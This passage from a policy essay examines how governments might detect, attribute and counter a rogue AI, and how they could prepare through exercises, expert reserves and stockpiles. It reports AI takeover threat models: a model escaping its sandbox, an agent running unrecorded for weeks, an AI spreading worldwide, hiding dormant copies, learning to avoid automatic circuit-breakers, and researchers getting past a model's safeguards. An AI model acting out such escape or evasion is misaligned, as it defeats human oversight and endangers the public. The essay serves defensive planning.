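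Players therefore looked for steps that made sense whoever was responsible. They suggested strengthening the cyber defences of critical infrastructure and military communications, isolating data centres that might be compromised, and planning how to disable dangerous robots and vehicles. These steps could save a lot of time because defenders can begin them before finishing attribution.

The exercise is better evidence of what officials would worry about than of how fast they would act. Its designers decided that attribution would take a week, so the exercise can't be used to estimate how long it would really take. Many players thought an effective response to the rogue AI might be nearly impossible, but the scenario had the AI spread around the world by the second turn regardless of what they recommended in the first. Of the 50 players, 17 were current or former government officials and 33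 were analysts. Only the fourth run consisted entirely of officials.

Soldiers in Ukraine seldom have to ask which country sent a drone, but an attack by a rogue AI would usually be much harder to attribute. The difficulty depends on where the AI runs. OpenAI could identify its own agent from its records, but if an AI ran on stolen machines, investigators might find only its hacking tools, which a criminal gang could also have written.

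### Deciding to act

Somani and colleagues found no clear threshold at which a loss of control should trigger an emergency response. Without one, officials would have to agree that there was an emergency before they could discuss how to respond.

The US government's response to Mythos, an Anthropic model that is unusually good at finding security flaws, gives some idea of how long decisions take. Anthropic announced the model in April 2026, and the Treasury secretary and the chair of the Federal Reserve soon called Wall Street bank heads to an urgent meeting. *Trump signs executive order that allows voluntary federal vetting* (O'Brien, 2026) reports that President Trump was due to sign an order on advanced AI on 21 May but cancelled because he disliked the text. He signed a version on 2 June, about two months after Anthropic's announcement.

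The order invites developers to let the government examine their most advanced models for up to 30 days before release. According to Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026), an analysis by an American law firm, the order also creates classified tests under the National Security Agency and a clearinghouse for sharing information about software flaws. None of this was ready when Trump signed. The Washington Examiner's *Trump signs AI order creating voluntary system for early government access* (2026) reported that the order gave several agencies another 60 days for further work. Even if they finished on time, almost four months would have passed since the announcement of Mythos.

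The government was much quicker to restrict access to AI models. On 12 June the Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from using two new Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, days after the company unveiled them. Researchers at Amazon had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic said the ban forced it to withdraw both models for all users, according to ABC News' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Claude models after cybersecurity alarm* (2026). Officials lifted the restrictions on 30 June, though Mythos 5 returned only to selected American organizations.

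A government can use its existing powers within days, but it needs months to build a process that several agencies can run. The quick option did some harm here, because for 18 days defenders could not use the two models to look for flaws in their own software. Mythos was a warning rather than an attack. If power stations had been failing, officials might have settled on an order sooner, but they might also have chosen worse measures. *The Next Mythos Moments* (Leicht and Phillips-Robins, 2026) argues that a government without prepared options may be left with only a crackdown.

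Defenders could make some decisions before an emergency. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) distinguishes accidents from hostile AI. In an accident, many automated systems might react to one another faster than people can follow, for instance by competing for electricity or money. The paper proposes automatic circuit-breakers for such cases, like the rules that halt trading when share prices collapse. These work because the problem ends when the systems stop interacting.

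Gruetzemacher recommends that officials authorize a series of increasingly drastic steps against a hostile AI. An adversary can learn how an automatic rule works and then avoid triggering it, or trigger it deliberately to shut down a hospital network. But human authorization is slower, and Gruetzemacher accepts that some incidents could move faster than people can decide. One compromise would be to let a duty officer take the mildest step, such as disconnecting a single data centre, and leave anything larger to political leaders.

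### Building a fix and getting it installed

AI can help attackers find new methods. Anthropic warned in 2026 that hackers could use Mythos, which is skilled at finding software flaws, to attack critical computer networks, ABC News reported. After Amazon's researchers got around Fable 5's safeguards, that model could also find such flaws and potentially exploit them.

The same skill helps defenders find flaws before attackers do. Before Mythos-class models were released more widely, Mozilla, which makes Firefox, and the security company Palo Alto Networks used a private version of Mythos to find and fix weaknesses in their own products. Leicht and Phillips-Robins think a head start of a few weeks may have been enough for such defenders. By 2 June Anthropic was giving access to another 150 organizations.

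A software patch protects only the people who install it. In March 2017 Microsoft released a patch for a flaw in Windows. Two months later the WannaCry malware used that flaw to infect hundreds of thousands of computers whose owners had not installed the patch, including many in British hospitals. If 10,000 organizations use a faulty program and 99 percent of them patch it within a week, an attacker still has 100 targets. AI could speed up installation too, but the owner of a power station may reasonably refuse to let software change the station's controls without a test. Some flaws also need more than a patch. If someone broke a digital signature method that banks used to approve payments, its designers could withdraw it in a day, but every bank would still need a replacement.

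The government may also lack people who can study a hostile model. *Building AI Surge Capacity*, from the Institute for Law & AI, found that most of the necessary experts work outside the federal government and that even expedited hiring routinely takes three to six months. A Secret clearance typically takes several months, and the highest clearances can take more than a year. Foreign citizens generally can't get a clearance, which excludes many AI researchers in the United States.

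Each fast way for agencies to bring in outside AI experts has a drawback. One lets agencies borrow staff from universities and nonprofits but not from commercial AI companies. Another lets them bring in company employees as consultants but bars those consultants from work that regular government staff already do. Experts who own shares in an AI company may also have to sell them to avoid a conflict of interest, even for a few weeks' work.

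### Options of last resort

Governments might consider much more destructive measures against an AI that had already spread around the world. In the RAND paper *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, Vermeer (2025) examines three such measures that one country could in principle carry out alone and at short notice.

The electromagnetic pulse from a nuclear explosion high above the atmosphere could damage electronics over a very large area. A global internet shutdown would cut the links between copies of the rogue AI. The third option is to release specialized AI programs, which Vermeer calls tool AI, to work against the rogue one.

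None of them is reliable, according to Deep News' *No "Ultimate Weapon" Against AI* (2025), a summary of the study. Other nuclear powers might mistake the explosion for an attack and retaliate. Shutting down the entire internet would be nearly impossible because it consists of many separately run networks, and doing so would devastate the economy. The summary also reports serious uncertainties about using AI against AI.

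Starting one of these measures might take hours, but ending it safely could take far longer. Gruetzemacher points out that a hostile AI could leave dormant copies of itself on devices worldwide. If engineers restored power and networks before removing the copies, the AI could start again. During a shutdown, people who depend on powered medical equipment could die. He therefore wants governments to make food, medicine and electricity supplies more resilient, partly so that leaders would be more willing to order a shutdown if they needed one.

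### The case that a rogue AI would stay ahead

A rogue AI that attacks through software can change its methods without a budget line or a factory. A Ukrainian brigade that discovers a better way to fly drones still has to train other pilots, but identical copies of an AI could use a discovery as soon as they received it.

The AI would also have fewer stages to get through, since it would have to notice that a method had stopped working and find another, but would not need agreement from ministries, companies or foreign governments. Suppose it changed its methods every week and defenders needed five days to respond, which is how long Services Australia took just to confirm the flaw after OpenAI had told it where to look. By the response-delay formula used earlier for jammers, defenders would be protected 29 percent of the time.

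An AI could also prepare before anyone detected it. Somani and colleagues warn that containment may fail if a system has already gained control of significant resources. The Medicare agent went unrecorded for weeks even though it ran inside the company that built it and, as far as anyone has reported, was not trying to hide.

Outsiders often can't yet use the most capable models. The Medicare agent was an internal model that lacked the usual safeguards. If such a model escaped, defenders outside the company might have to rely on weaker systems. The armed forces wait months for new commercial models, so theirs might be weaker still.

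### The case for the defenders

A rogue AI would still depend on physical things that people control. Gruetzemacher lists data centres, networks, robots, factories and electricity. Today's most capable models run on specialized chips, and most of those are in buildings whose owners can cut the power. Defenders would therefore start with far more computing power than an AI that had to steal or rent it. A shortage of computing power would limit how many copies the AI could run and, above all, how much it could improve itself through further training.

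Governments have legal powers that an AI lacks. They can order a data centre to disconnect a customer, seize equipment and freeze bank accounts. The June ban on Anthropic's models shows that officials can use such powers within days. These powers are weaker abroad, which is why the players in Smith and colleagues' game wanted a channel to China in place before any crisis.

Defenders also have AI systems, and they know more than attackers do about what they are protecting. A software company can give its AI the full source code, test results and a list of known faults, while an outsider often has to probe the finished product. Fixing a flaw also generally removes one way in for good, whereas an enemy whose radio frequency is jammed can keep switching to others.

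Companies could act without waiting for a government purchase or an act of Congress. Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that in August 2026 OpenAI paused frontier training efforts and moved resources towards safety after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, an isolated test environment.

Voluntary action has limits, though. OpenAI took 29 days to email Services Australia after recording the breach. Leicht and Phillips-Robins worry that a company might hesitate to report a dangerous ability in its next model to a government with a record of sudden bans. Nobody can recall an open-source model once people have downloaded it.

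In July 2025, Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, made a broader case for defence in a reply to *AI 2027*, a scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues. In the scenario's pessimistic ending, AI systems kill nearly everyone with biological weapons in 2030. Kokotajlo (2025) shared the reply for discussion in *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*. Buterin's main objection was that the scenario gives the leading AI enormous new powers while everyone else's defences barely improve. He argued that if AI can transform medicine and industry within a few years, people should also be able to use it to detect new diseases and clean the air in buildings.

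Buterin considered a decisive victory through disease, hacking or persuasion "far from a slam-dunk". He expected defenders against hacking to gain the advantage in the long run. One of his graphs, included with the narrated version from LessWrong (30+ Karma) (2025), shows bugs per 1,000 lines of code declining between 1990 and 2025.

That decline is encouraging, but programs have also become much longer, and an attacker may need only one bug. Buterin's main objection is sound if many people and companies control capable AI systems that a rogue AI can't corrupt. It is weaker in the *AI 2027* scenario, where the AI systems run much of the economy and the armed forces before they attack. In that case the attacker could control the air filters and the factories that make them.

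Much depends on how early defenders notice the rogue AI. Against an AI with a few thousand stolen chips, their advantages in computing power and legal authority look overwhelming. If the AI already ran essential services, shutting down any of its systems would hurt the defenders too. Defenders also need AI systems they can trust, but theirs may share hidden faults with the rogue one if the same company trained both.

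### Where the drone comparison fails and where it holds

The war in Ukraine is a poor guide to detecting a rogue AI. When a drone hits a truck, the defenders know they have been attacked and often how, and their engineers can take apart the wreckage. A careful AI might leave little evidence to examine. Players in the RAND exercise wanted to capture and study copies of the rogue model, the nearest equivalent to collecting crashed drones, but they doubted the government had the skills to do it quickly.

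Ukraine's drone war is a poor guide to how long each round of adaptation would last, because a rogue AI and the defenders could each make many software changes in the time a drone factory takes to fill one order.

The comparison holds much better when the countermeasure is physical. Ukraine had 22 months' warning of jet-powered attack drones and plenty of motivation, yet in December 2026 it still had no cheap interceptor in mass production. Water companies that needed manual controls for thousands of pumps would face similar problems with design, parts and installation. A large power transformer can take two years or more to arrive even in normal times.

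Biological attack is the most worrying case because a pathogen reproduces on its own once it is spreading, while defenders have to manufacture every mask, air filter and vaccine dose. An AI would probably need people or laboratory equipment to make the pathogen, which might give defenders an early chance to stop it. Leicht and Phillips-Robins similarly contrast Mythos, where defenders could patch their code in weeks, with biological threats, where vaccines and protective equipment have long lead times.

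Ukraine's experience also suggests that defenders can rely on existing tools in the meantime. Ukraine shot down most of the jets with fighters and missiles it already had. A hospital whose network is under attack could go back to paper records and local backups if it has kept them and its staff still know how to use them. Such measures are inconvenient, but they work against many kinds of attack.

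### Preparing in advance

Most proposals for preparation try to get slow work done before a crisis starts. They help at different stages.

| Preparation | Stages it would shorten most | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Exercises and agreed plans | Attribution and decision | They produce no equipment |
| Standing contracts | Attribution and building | The experts may be busy elsewhere |
| Reserve staff | Attribution and building | Setting up the reserve takes money and new rules |
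| Stockpiles and backup systems | Building and deployment of physical defences | They may not suit the actual threat |

Exercises take the least effort of these preparations. RAND's took only two hours, and the players didn't have to prepare. *Prepared, Not Paralyzed* (2025), from the Washington think tank CNAS, recommends holding regular exercises with companies and nonprofits, writing contingency plans that would let officials act faster, and reviewing every serious incident. It also recommends that AI companies help update the government's playbooks for cyber incidents.

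A good exercise would send real messages. If OpenAI and Services Australia had practised together, they would probably have discovered that an urgent warning could end up in a public inbox, and fixing that would have saved a day or two. A reporting deadline would have saved more time. Somani and colleagues suggest that governments consider mandatory reporting. If the law had given OpenAI three days from 12 August to tell the victim, Services Australia would have heard by 15 August instead of 10 September.

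Officials could also use exercises to settle who may order which step. For example, some of RAND's players wanted to ask the public to destroy dangerous machines, while others feared civilians would wreck equipment that the response needed. It would be much better to resolve that disagreement before millions of people are waiting for instructions.

Standing contracts address the hiring delay. LawAI proposes "zero-hour" arrangements, in which the government pays experts a retainer to be available as soon as a crisis begins. Agencies could also sign broad contracts with several companies in advance and then order specific work as needed. These contracts take a long time to negotiate, so an agency that started negotiating after the first attack would gain little. Another problem is that an AI emergency might affect the experts' own employers, who would want them at work.

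A national AI reserve would be more ambitious. LawAI wants the government to vet experts from companies, universities and nonprofits, arrange their clearances in advance, and train them together. Members would get pay and job protection like those of military reservists. If a crisis began on 1 March, experts hired through the existing fast routes would arrive between June and September, while reserve members might start within days. If the AI changed its methods every month, it would have done so at least three times before the new hires arrived.

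The reserve is probably worth the extra trouble for work that needs secret information and people who already know one another. Contracts would be enough for many other tasks, such as testing a patch. LawAI thinks that, of its six recommendations, only a reserve might meet the need by itself, but a reserve would also require the most political support. Either arrangement would need frequent updates, because someone who understood the leading models two years ago may not understand the current ones.

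Physical threats call for stockpiling equipment in advance. Leicht and Phillips-Robins recommend storing protective equipment, monitoring for new pathogens, and screening orders for synthetic DNA so that suppliers don't unknowingly help someone build a weapon. RAND's players wanted backup systems for finance, food and health care, and communications that a rogue AI could not easily compromise.

A stockpiled vaccine is useless if the attacker uses a different virus, whereas a good respirator protects against many airborne diseases. Spare transformers and manual controls help whether an AI, a foreign army or a storm has cut the power. General-purpose equipment may protect less well against any one threat, but a government can justify buying it even if it doubts that a rogue AI will ever appear.
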